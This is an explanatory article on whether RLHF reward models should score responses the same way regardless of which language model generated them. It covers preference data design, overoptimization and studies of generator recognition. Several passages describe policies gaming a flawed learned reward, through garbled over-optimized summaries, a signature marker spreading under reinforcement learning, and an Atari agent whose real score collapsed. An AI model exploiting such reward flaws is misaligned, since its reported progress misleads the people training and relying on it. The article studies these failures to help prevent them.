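# Should reward models be invariant to which policy generated a response?

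## Background: preference data, generating policies and invariance

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which someone picked the better of two responses to the same prompt, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) recommended it as a way to separate learning what a user wants from learning how to bring it about. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes this two-stage procedure as standard, though it also covers newer methods that don't use a separate reward model.

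The responses in the comparisons come from particular language models. Reinforcement learning then produces a new model whose responses differ from theirs, and the reward model has to score those too. Some of what the reward model learned may hold only for the models that supplied its data. This is a reason to require that a reward model behave the same way whichever model wrote the response, but whether that is a good idea depends on some details of how reward models work.

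### From comparisons to scores

In this literature, a policy is a language model, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The generating policy of a response, or its generator, is the model checkpoint that produced it, together with the sampling settings used.

Most preference datasets mix responses from several generators. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. For each post, they sampled summaries from the policy they were training, the policy they had started with and various baselines, and added the summary the Reddit user had written. Paid labelers then chose between two summaries at a time, which gave 64,832 comparisons in the published dataset. An AI judge can replace the labelers without changing the later steps.

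Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, the weaker of the two models, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, but opened with a remark about its last update and closed with advice to check recent sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

To turn such choices into scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

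$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward advantage of 1 gives a response a 73% chance of winning, and an advantage of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over the dataset. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points below.

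The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any of the predicted preferences. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues had to choose one, so they shifted their scores to make the human-written summaries average 0.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with a single numerical output. In the simplest version, the rest of the network converts the prompt and response into a long list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and the score is a weighted sum of them, $\eta^\top \phi(x,y)$. Fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In the PRISM pair, that difference includes the name of the right president, the length of the answer, the remark about the last update and the advice at the end. The regression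 can put weight on any of these that goes together with winning often enough, and nothing in the Bradley-Terry formula favors the right name over the remark.

### The reinforcement learning step

With a reward model in hand, developers sample responses from the policy, score them, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. They do not let the score rise at any price. Stiennon and colleagues gave each response the reward

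$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the policy in training and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the supervised model from which it started, a language model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Averaged over the new policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, hence the name KL penalty. If the new policy has become 100 times as likely as the old one to write a certain response, that response costs it $4.6\beta$. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the outputs from straying too far from those in the reward model's training data, which is the purpose that matters here.

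With a small $\beta$, the policy drifts far from the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimized a policy against an early version of their reward model. One Reddit user had summarized his own post by saying that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary of the same post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and continues with swearing and pleas for help. In its summary of a post about a broken fridge, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair. The summaries roughly preserve the gist of each post, but neither people nor the supervised model write like this. The policy's KL divergence from the supervised model had reached 250. If that was computed with natural logarithms, a typical summary from the optimized policy is about $e^{250}$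 times more probable under that policy than under the supervised model, so labelers comparing the supervised model's samples would almost certainly never see one.

Overoptimization occurs when the learned reward keeps rising under optimization while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues found that, according to their labelers, light optimization improved summaries but heavy optimization made them worse. Overoptimization also occurs outside text. Leike and colleagues reproduce an earlier experiment on Atari games, in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned more and more learned reward as its actual game score collapsed.

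### Covariate shift and misspecification

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains overoptimization as a combination of two conditions, both of which have standard names in statistics.

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the rule linking input to label stays the same. For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the preference. Reinforcement learning changes which responses appear but not what people think of a given pair of texts, at least if they judge the texts without knowing which policy generated them.

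Misspecification means that no reward model in the class being trained equals the true reward. Without it, covariate shift would do little harm given unlimited, sufficiently varied data, because the true reward gives the best predictions under every policy and training would find it whichever policy supplied the data. With misspecification, training can only find the model that best fits the responses in the data, and which model that is depends on the policy that generated them.

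A toy example shows how badly a reward model can fail on responses unlike those it was trained on. Suppose the true reward depends only on an answer's length $L$ in words and equals $-((L-100)/50)^2$, so that 100 words is ideal. The reward model must be a straight line in $L$, and every labeled pair compares a 40-word answer with an 80-word one. Their true rewards are $-1.44$ and $-0.16$, so people prefer the longer answer 78% of the time, and a line that rises by 0.032 per word predicts this perfectly. If reinforcement learning then pushes answers to 200 words, the line scores a 200-word answer 3.84 points above an 80-word one and predicts that people will prefer it 98% of the time. Its true reward is 3.84 points lower, so people prefer it only 2% of the time. No number of additional labels on the original pairs would reveal the error.

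Replacing the lines with parabolas would not be enough, because many parabolas fit a comparison between just two lengths. The data would also need a third length. Large neural networks are much more flexible than straight lines, and a good part of their trouble is probably of this second kind, where the labeled responses don't determine the scores of unfamiliar ones.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on the damage that covers both cases. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, they prove that the error in a policy's average score is at most

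$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2} \times (\text{root-mean-square error on the training distribution})$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's responses have moved from the reward model's training data. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the policy has not moved, the average score is off by at most 0.1. If $\chi^2$ has grown to 24, the guarantee weakens to 0.5, which is half the scale. This is a ceiling and not a forecast, and a reward model may do much better. But the ceiling disappears altogether once the policy writes responses that had no chance of appearing in the training data.

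### Learning what stays the same

It would help to be able to tell, from the training data alone, which of a reward model's learned patterns will still hold under a new policy. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen developed a general statistical approach to this kind of problem in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), and *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) brought it to neural networks. The data must come in several environments, which are parts with their own distributions, such as measurements from different places or times. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the example of a network that has to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the network can do well by looking at the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Now suppose that 80% of the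 cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between background and animal varies from country to country, while the link between shape and animal does not. Pooled training, which is ordinary training on all the data together, ignores this difference. Invariant learning uses it to make the model rely on shape, because a relation that holds in every environment is more likely to hold in a new one.

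Stability across environments is not conclusive evidence, because the environments have to differ in the respect that matters. If the pasture figure had been 80% in both countries, the background would have looked as stable as the shape. Splitting one dataset into two random halves gives no information about which relations are stable. Some stable relations also predict poorly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which the method of Arjovsky and colleagues selects an invariant predictor that does worse in unseen environments.

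Invariance can be applied to reward models by treating each generating policy as an environment, consisting of the responses or pairs that came from it. A pair whose responses came from two different policies belongs to an environment for that pairing. The proposal is appealing because reinforcement learning in RLHF always produces a new policy, and therefore a new environment for the reward model.

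### Two answers

In the South African president example, GPT-4's remark about its last update is close to a generator signature, a feature that reveals which policy wrote a text without making the text better or worse. If GPT-4 wins most of its comparisons, a reward model can learn to score the remark highly, and reinforcement learning will then produce a policy that hedges about its last update whether or not it can answer correctly. Among pairs in which GPT-4 wrote both responses, the remark would presumably predict very little about which one is preferred. The argument for invariance is that requiring it could expose this difference and remove the reward model's reliance on the remark.

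But GPT-4 also got the president right. If it is generally right more often than Flan-T5-XXL, there is a quality gap between them, meaning a difference in average true reward on the same prompts, and a good reward model should give GPT-4 higher scores on average. Requiring equal average scores would penalize a policy for being better. It would also work against reinforcement learning, which aims to move from a worse policy to a better one. In the photograph example, this would be like requiring both countries to have the same proportion of cows.

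It is often hard to say which side of this line a feature falls on. Length is the standard example. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit also made the summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges, so it favored length more than people do. But a longer summary can also cover more of the post, which people value. A policy that writes longer summaries than other policies may be better partly for that reason. In that case, length both helps identify the policy and makes its summaries better.

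Whether a reward model should be invariant to the generating policy depends on what has to stay the same across policies. One possible requirement is that a response scoring 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, whichever policies generated the two. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the true reward meets this requirement however much better GPT-4 is than Flan-T5-XXL. Another possible requirement is that scores have the same distribution for both models, which the true reward violates if one model is better on average.

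## What comparisons within and between policies can teach a reward model

Adding 5 to every response's score changes no Bradley-Terry predictions, but adding 5 only to one policy's responses changes some. Which predictions change depends on how the dataset pairs responses.

### Offsets between policies

Give each policy $e$ a constant $c_e$, its offset, and add it to the score of every response that $e$ wrote. If $y_1$ came from policy $e$ and $y_2$ from policy $f$, the difference between their new scores is

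$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c_e\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)+c_f\big)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)+(c_e-c_f)$$

In a within-policy pair, one policy wrote both responses, so $e=f$ and the offsets cancel. The predicted preference and the training loss are therefore the same for every value of $c_e$. Within-policy pairs, however many there are, can't determine whether GPT-4's answers should score 3 points above Flan-T5-XXL's or 3 points below. The offsets cancel even if they vary with the prompt, such as by putting GPT-4 ahead on history and behind on poetry, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

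In a cross-policy pair, where the responses come from different policies, $c_e-c_f$ stays in the formula and shifts the predicted preference. With enough of these pairs, we can determine that difference. Not every two policies have to be compared directly, since comparing A with B and B with C also determines the level of A relative to C. But if no chain of comparisons connects two groups of policies, we can't determine the level of one group relative to the other.

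The leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, is a familiar example of offsets. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, fit one Bradley-Terry coefficient per model and set the first model's coefficient to zero. If we treat the leaderboard as a reward model, it consists only of offsets, so it gives every answer from a given model the same score regardless of content.

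### Offsets have to go through the text

An ordinary reward model can't do this directly, because its input is a prompt and a response, without the name of the policy. As Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) point out in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, it can infer the generator's identity only from the style and behavior of the text. That is usually enough. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier, trained on texts from several models, that identifies with very high accuracy which model wrote a text. Shuffling the words barely lowers the accuracy, so word choice alone must be strong evidence of which model wrote the text.

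So a reward model can raise GPT-4's scores by a constant only if it puts weight on some feature that GPT-4's texts have and other texts lack. This changes the problem in two ways.

A reward model uses the same feature weights for every policy, so within-policy pairs also affect how it compares responses from different policies. If it learns from pairs of GPT-4 answers that people prefer correct dates, it will also score a GPT-4 answer with a correct date above a Flan-T5-XXL answer with a wrong one, though no label ever compared the two models. The only features that within-policy pairs teach it nothing about are those that never differ between two responses from the same policy. These can be harmless habits, but they can also affect quality. Suppose GPT-4 always names the right South African president and Flan-T5-XXL always names the wrong one. Then only a cross-policy pair can teach the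 reward model that people prefer the right name, but in that pair the right name appears alongside GPT-4's remark about its last update.

The other change is that an offset can spread to other policies. Any policy can get a bonus for the remark about the last update by starting to make the remark, whereas a true constant for GPT-4 would apply only to GPT-4's responses.

### Two policies and a marker

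We can calculate how strong this incentive is in a small invented dataset. Each response is either good, with a true reward of 2, or bad, with a true reward of 0. A strong policy S writes a good response 80% of the time and a weak policy W 40% of the time, independently of each other. Their average true rewards are 1.6 and 0.8, a quality gap of 0.8. All of S's responses and none of W's contain a marker, such as a certain opening phrase, that people neither like nor dislike. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a good response beats a bad one with probability $\sigma(2)=0.881$, and two responses of equal quality each win half the time.

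A cross-policy pair can come out in four ways:

| S's response | W's response | Share of pairs | People prefer S's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | bad | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | 88.1% |
| good | good | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% | 50% |
| bad | bad | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% | 50% |
| bad | good | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | 11.9% |

A reward model that looks only at the marker picks S every time. It is right in

$$0.48(0.881)+0.44(0.5)+0.08(0.119)=65.2\%$$

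of the pairs. The true reward picks the good response when exactly one is good, which happens in 56% of pairs, and has to guess in the other 44%. It is right in

$$0.56(0.881)+0.44(0.5)=71.3\%$$

of them. Nothing can do better than this, because the remaining errors come from noise in the preferences. A reward model that knows nothing about quality therefore gets 15.2 of the 21.3 percentage points that separate guessing from perfection.

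The training loss gives a less flattering picture of the marker. Its best bonus is the one that predicts a 65.2% win rate, which is $\log(0.652/0.348)=0.629$ points. The loss is then

$$-0.652\log 0.652-0.348\log 0.348=0.646$$

Guessing costs $\log 2=0.693$ per pair. For the true reward, a pair with one good and one bad response costs $-0.881\log 0.881-0.119\log 0.119=0.365$ on average, and a pair of equals costs 0.693, so its loss is

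$$0.56(0.365)+0.44(0.693)=0.510$$

By this measure the marker achieves only about a quarter of the possible improvement over guessing. Accuracy on cross-policy pairs understates the difference between learning quality and learning which policy wrote each response.

The marker's success closely resembles a result from real votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Chatbot Arena votes on models whose versions stayed fixed. In 646,299 votes that named a winner, on pairs of models at least 20 rating points apart, the higher-rated model won 66.7% of the time. Someone could have predicted the winner that often by always picking the higher-rated model, without reading either answer. The figure excludes ties, votes that both answers were bad, and pairs less than 20 points apart, so we shouldn't expect the same accuracy on all Arena pairs. On Arena's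 rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the marker's bonus of 0.629 equals 109 points.

Within-policy pairs expose a reward model that relies on the marker, because the marker never differs between two responses from S or two from W. Such a model scores 50% on these pairs, with a loss of 0.693. The true reward is right 62.2% of the time on pairs from S, with a loss of 0.588, and 68.3% of the time on pairs from W, with a loss of 0.536. It does worse here than on cross-policy pairs because within-policy responses differ in quality less often. Two responses from S differ 32% of the time and two from W 48% of the time, compared with 56% for one from each. A within-policy label therefore tends to carry less information about quality than a cross-policy label.

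Cross-policy pairs add information about how high one policy's scores should be relative to another's. Suppose a reward model matches the true reward except that it gives S's responses an unearned extra point. Its within-policy predictions don't change, but its predicted share of cross-policy wins for S rises from 65.2% to 80%, which doesn't match the data. Cross-policy labels also preserve the real gap of 0.8 between S and W, which a rule forcing equal average scores would erase.

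### Why training picks up the marker

If the reward model could measure quality perfectly, the best weight for the marker of which policy wrote a response would be zero, because the true reward already predicts the preferences as well as possible. The marker becomes useful when the model measures quality imperfectly, as it realistically will.

Suppose that the reward model correctly classifies responses as good or bad only 80% of the time, and that it classifies both responses in a cross-policy pair as good. S's response is then good with probability 0.94 and W's with probability 0.73, because W writes more bad responses that can be misclassified as good. People prefer S's response in 58% of such pairs. If the model classifies both as bad, S's response is still good with probability 0.5 and W's with probability 0.14, and people prefer S's in 64% of pairs. To predict these preferences correctly,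 the reward model has to give the marker a bonus of between 0.33 and 0.56 points. The bonus is accurate for responses from S and W, because the marker supplies information that the model's classification misses. It is wrong when another policy writes the marker without S's quality. This is the combination of misspecification and covariate shift that Ackermann and colleagues blame for overoptimization.

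Reinforcement learning produces the other policy. Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a version of W might start by writing the marker in 1% of its responses, regardless of quality. Training it with $\beta=0.1$ against the reward model whose only input is the marker multiplies the odds of the marker by $e^{6.29}$, about 540, so the marker appears in 84.5% of the optimized policy's responses. The average learned reward rises by 0.53 points, but the share of good responses stays at 40%.

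More within-policy pairs help with this only indirectly. They contain no evidence about a marker that never varies within a policy, so they can't directly lower its bonus. But they can make the reward model's quality estimates more accurate, which leaves less for the marker to explain. If those estimates are right 95% of the time, people prefer S's response in 52% of the pairs where both look good, down from 58%, and the bonus that fits those pairs shrinks to 0.09.

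Real signatures are rarely so clean. If S writes the marker in 90% of its responses and W in 10%, then 18% of within-policy pairs differ in it, and people prefer the marked response in half of those, which is direct evidence that the marker is worthless. But pooled training makes poor use of this evidence. For a reward model that sees only the marker, the best bonus on cross-policy pairs alone is 0.61. Adding an equal number of within-policy pairs lowers it only to 0.50, because pooling averages the strong association across policies with the lack of one within them.

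At the opposite extreme, the generator determines the label in some datasets. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, in which GPT-4 wrote every chosen response and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model wrote every rejected one. If the invented dataset were built this way, S would always win. A marker bonus of 5 points would then reduce the loss to 0.007 even if the reward model ignored quality, and a larger bonus would reduce it further.

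Wang and colleagues observed something like this when training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model and treats the change in a response's log-probability as its reward. When GPT-4o supplied the chosen responses and the model being trained supplied the rejected ones, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. When the model being trained supplied both, and an existing reward model picked the best and worst, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's chosen responses from the rejected ones by a wide margin.

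The models that learned faster were also less safe. Across six models, training on a model's own responses alone left it least likely to give in to prompts designed to extract harmful answers. Training on a pool of responses from several policies did worse, and training a model to automatically prefer a stronger model's or a human's response did worst. The methods hardly differed on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The safety results fit the idea that the easy pairs taught style instead of safety, but the methods also differed in other ways. A model's own responses are closer to what it will write after training, and GPT-4o's responses were preferred automatically, without a check that each was the safer one in its pair. The loss curves are therefore better evidence for the shortcut than the safety scores.

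Whether separate reward models take the same shortcut is an empirical question. Both Verhoeven and colleagues and *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) report that trained reward models respond to model-specific style.

### How real datasets form their pairs

Preference datasets differ enormously in the mix of pairs they offer, often for reasons that have nothing to do with invariance.

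Every comparison in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is between responses from different policies. Four different models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, responded to each of 63,967 instructions, and GPT-4 scored the responses, which gave 340,025 pairs. To weaken any link between style and quality, Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same series, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that similar styles would appear at different levels of quality.

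The invented dataset gives an idea of how much this can achieve. Suppose it also included a third policy that writes the marker as reliably as S but is no better than W, so it beats W half the time. If the data contained equal numbers of pairs from S against W and from the new policy against W, the marked response would win 57.6% of them, and the best marker-only bonus would fall by about half, from 0.629 to 0.307. Removing the rest of the bonus would also require good responses without the marker, in the right proportion, and every other signature in the pool would need the same two additions.

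Chatbot Arena also pairs different models. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 of them. Chiang and colleagues showed voters more pairs of similarly performing models, because those were the hardest to rank. This also helps reward modeling, since knowing which model wrote a response is less useful for predicting the vote when the two models are about equally good.

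PRISM contains both kinds of pair. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk with 21 models. In the first turn, up to four different models responded, and the participant rated each response on a slider. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two sampled responses in each later turn. The pair about the South African president compares GPT-4 with Flan-T5-XXL, so it must have come from a first turn.

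Verhoeven and colleagues count 57,900 usable pairs across 8,000 conversations with about 27,200 turns. Each turn after the first can provide only one pair, so at most 19,200 pairs are within-policy and at least two thirds are cross-policy. The within-policy pairs are also unevenly spread, because a model has them only in conversations where the participant preferred its response in the first turn. The models that people liked least therefore have the fewest, and those few come from the participants who happened to like them. Kirk and colleagues found that two responses from the same model were more similar in style and content than responses from different models, and that their ratings were closer together, which is the weaker signal that the invented dataset would lead one to expect.

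In Community Alignment, one model writes all the responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed people four candidate responses per turn and asked them to pick the best, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes. Each choice yields three pairs, matching the best response with each of the others, whose order is unknown. The full dataset has 233,319 comparisons. Verhoeven and colleagues took 137,000 pairs from its English part, where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the responses they used.

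Zhang and colleagues used one model but arguably more than one policy. For the first turn of each conversation, they prompted the model to write three deliberately different responses together, and added a fourth that it wrote by default. If sampling settings count as part of the policy, comparing the default response with any of the other three is a cross-policy comparison. The responses written to differ may well be recognizable, for example by a more one-sided stance.

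Zhang and colleagues did this because ordinary repeated sampling produced too little variety. Averaged over 21 models, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled that way contained at least one that leaned toward traditional rather than secular values. Asking a model for four diverse responses at once raised the share to 60%.

Using more models did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues relabeled PRISM's first turns to favor one set of values or another, models fine-tuned on responses from all 21 generators barely moved toward those values. Fine-tuning on deliberately varied responses from a single model produced win rates of roughly 70% to 90% against the original model. They tuned policies and did not train separate reward models, but a reward model also can't learn a reliable weight for a feature that hardly ever differs between the two responses in a pair, whether those responses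 come from one policy or two.

Developers can also deliberately mix comparisons within and between policies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes sampling responses to each prompt from several intermediate models for diversity, then adding harder examples that compare multiple responses from the best of those models. If such a dataset records which model wrote each response, the comparisons between policies can show how their overall quality differs, while those within one policy can help check whether the reward model is relying on features that identify the policy.

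Rating each response on an absolute scale, as PRISM's participants did, is not a reliable substitute for comparing responses across policies, because raters' standards can change over time. Among the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, the share that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of unchanged models. But in the 2024 votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. If people had rated an old policy in 2023 and a new one in 2024, they would have judged the new policy by a stricter standard, and a reward model trained on those ratings would have learned too low an offset for it.

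## How far reward models recognize the generator

A feature that reveals the generator helps a reward model whenever its estimates of quality are imperfect, so we should expect trained reward models to use such features. Showing that they do is harder, because many measurements give the same result whether a reward model is rewarding a generator's habits or its better answers. For example, a reward model that scores GPT-4's answers above Flan-T5-XXL's may be doing either.

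### Model identity in PRISM

Verhoeven and colleagues studied what reward models memorize. They trained 25 reward models, all starting from the same one-billion-parameter Llama language model, on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same with Community Alignment. Each preference pair appeared in 20 of the 25 subsets, so five reward models were not trained on it. They kept all of a participant's pairs together so that a reward model couldn't learn that person's taste from one conversation and apply it to a held-out one.

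For each pair, they took the probability that a reward model gave to the response the person had actually chosen. They averaged it over the reward models that had trained on the pair, and separately over those that had not. The difference is the pair's counterfactual memorization:

$$\text{CM}=\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{chosen preferred})\mid \text{pair in training}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{chosen preferred})\mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

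If the averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the difference is 0.6, and the reward models could get this pair right only by memorizing it. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.85, the difference is 0.05, and the models had already learned nearly everything they needed from the other pairs.

Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict both averages and their difference from properties of the pair. These included the length and tone of the responses, whether a response refused the request, the participant's background, and which models wrote the two responses. They compared the properties using SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from each property. In PRISM, model identity contributed most to all three predictions, with an average absolute contribution of 0.47 for trained pairs, 0.44 for held-out pairs and 0.45 for memorization. The second-largest contribution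 came from the gap between the participant's two ratings for trained pairs (0.35) and from the length and complexity of the text for held-out pairs (0.36).

How much model identity explains depends on the measure. Verhoeven and colleagues found that model identity alone explained 27% of the variation among trained pairs, 12% among held-out pairs and only 2% of the variation in memorization. The rating gap alone explained more in all three cases.

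The reward models made more errors when the rejected response came from a usually better model. The increase was moderate on trained pairs and much larger on held-out pairs, especially for the least popular models. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associate each model's idiosyncratic output with user preference and memorize the exceptions. They consider model identity a dataset artifact that carries little information about human preference in general.

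The first conclusion may well be right, but a reward model unaffected by style would also make these errors. In the invented dataset with the strong policy S and the weak policy W, the true reward gives people's choice an average probability of 74% when they prefer S's response, but only 51% when they prefer W's. W's response is better in only 20% of the pairs it wins. In 63% of them the two responses are equally good, so no reward model can do better than chance, and in the other 16% people happened to pick a bad response over a good one.

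A reward model can fit such upsets only by memorizing them. In this dataset, W wins six out of every seven upsets because S more often has the good response. Even a reward model that judged only quality would therefore show more memorization where S, the better model, lost.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models did worse when the same model had written both responses, particularly on pairs from the reward models' training data. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because even the true reward does worse on within-policy pairs.

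Verhoeven and colleagues ranked the 21 models by the average rating PRISM's participants gave them and by the average score reward models gave them. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.81 to 0.85, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that model identity predicts little about human preference, at least among these participants. But tau doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models, so a reward model that doubled every gap would have the same tau as one that got every gap right.

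The study has other limits. As Verhoeven and colleagues say, the SHAP values describe associations, not what happens inside the reward models. A smaller run with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but most reward models in use are larger. Most importantly for invariance, the study held out participants but not generators. The five reward models that weren't trained on a given pair had still been trained on thousands of responses from the models that wrote it, so the study doesn't show how they would treat an unfamiliar policy.

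Removing differences between generators doesn't stop a reward model from learning other peculiarities of its dataset. In Community Alignment, one model wrote every response, but the reward models still had to memorize the choices of participants with at most a secondary education. Those participants didn't differ noticeably from the others in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them had come from a second wave of recruitment.

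### Predicting the winner without watching the video

In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) made the clearest attempt so far to separate signatures from quality. They studied reward models that score videos generated from a text prompt. Their benchmark isolates single properties of a video, and they also asked how much of the existing benchmarks one could predict from the generators' names.

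The identity-only baseline divides each benchmark's human-labeled pairs into five parts. It predicts the winner of each pair by picking whichever of the two generators won more of their head-to-head comparisons in the other four parts. On all three benchmarks, it did better than VideoReward, a reward model trained on human comparisons that had the highest average on the new benchmark.

| Benchmark | Generators | Identity only | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
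|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

Only one of the nine reward models beat the baseline on VideoGen-RewardBench, by a tenth of a point. Two beat it on GenAI-Bench and none on VBench-2.0. The comparison slightly favors the baseline because it learns from the benchmark's own labels, while the reward models were trained on other data.

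A high score for the baseline means that people like some generators much more than others. On VideoGen-RewardBench, EasyAnimate v4 won 16.8% of its comparisons and Kling 1.5 won 80.9%. Any honest set of votes on those two would be easy to predict, so a high score doesn't mean that the labels are bad. A similar figure for text is the 66.7% of Chatbot Arena votes that went to the higher-rated language model. The baseline measures how much accuracy a reward model could get from recognizing generators, not whether any reward model takes that shortcut. Accuracy below the baseline is therefore no evidence that a reward model can judge individual responses.

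The new benchmark provides some evidence that reward models are better at telling generators apart than at detecting shuffled frames. In one kind of pair, a stronger and a smaller generator render the same prompt, and PickScore, a reward model originally for images, prefers the stronger generator's video 89.6% of the time. In another kind, both videos contain the same frames, but one has them out of order. People always noticed the shuffling in a check of 45 such pairs. PickScore was right 45.0% of the time, and VideoReward, the best of the nine reward models, was right 60.8% of the time. PickScore's failure is expected because it scores frames separately, but most of the other models did no better than chance either. GenAI-Bench ranks the nine reward models in exactly the order of their accuracy at spotting the smaller generator, but its ranking doesn't show whether they detect shuffled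 frames.

### Comparing win rates with people's

We can test whether a reward model overrates certain generators by comparing each generator's win rate in human judgments with its win rate under the reward model. A real quality gap should appear in both. If the reward model gives weight to a generator's signature, the two win rates should differ where the signature does not correspond to quality.

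Li and colleagues made this comparison for the four generators in VBench-2.0. VideoReward's training data included versions of two of them, Kling and CogVideo. The last column shows IsoVRM-VR, which is VideoReward trained further on pairs that Li and colleagues constructed.

| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Wins according to people | VideoReward | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | yes | 64.6% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
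| Sora | no | 61.9% | 47.9% | 70.2% |
| HunyuanVideo | no | 47.6% | 41.1% | 42.9% |
| CogVideo | yes | 28.1% | 40.9% | 9.7% |

VideoReward rates both familiar generators higher than people do and both unfamiliar ones lower. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model carries over a ranking of generators from its training data. VideoReward puts the four generators in the same order as people do, so a rank correlation like the one for PRISM would have been 1 and would not have shown these differences in ratings.

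The evidence is thin. Li and colleagues point out that such a pattern over four generators would arise by chance one time in eight, which is the probability that four coin flips separate the familiar generators from the unfamiliar ones in either direction. The entry for Kling is also uncertain, because VBench-2.0 uses a different version from the two in the training data.

The reward model's errors could also explain the two largest deviations. A reward model that picked videos at random would give every generator a 50% win rate, so one that is often wrong will pull all the win rates toward 50%. In the main comparison, VideoReward agreed with people on only 56.3% of VBench-2.0 pairs. Errors at that rate could account for CogVideo's rise from 28.1% to 40.9%, and most of Sora's fall to 47.9%, without any signature. They don't explain the deviations for Kling and HunyuanVideo, which move away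 from 50%, but those are only about half as large.

Li and colleagues also observe that VideoReward's 40.9% for CogVideo is close to CogVideo's 44.8% win rate in VideoGen-RewardBench. This similarity means less than it might seem to, because CogVideo had different opponents there and a reward model stores scores, not win rates. The model could reproduce an old win rate against new opponents only if it also scored those opponents in just the right way.

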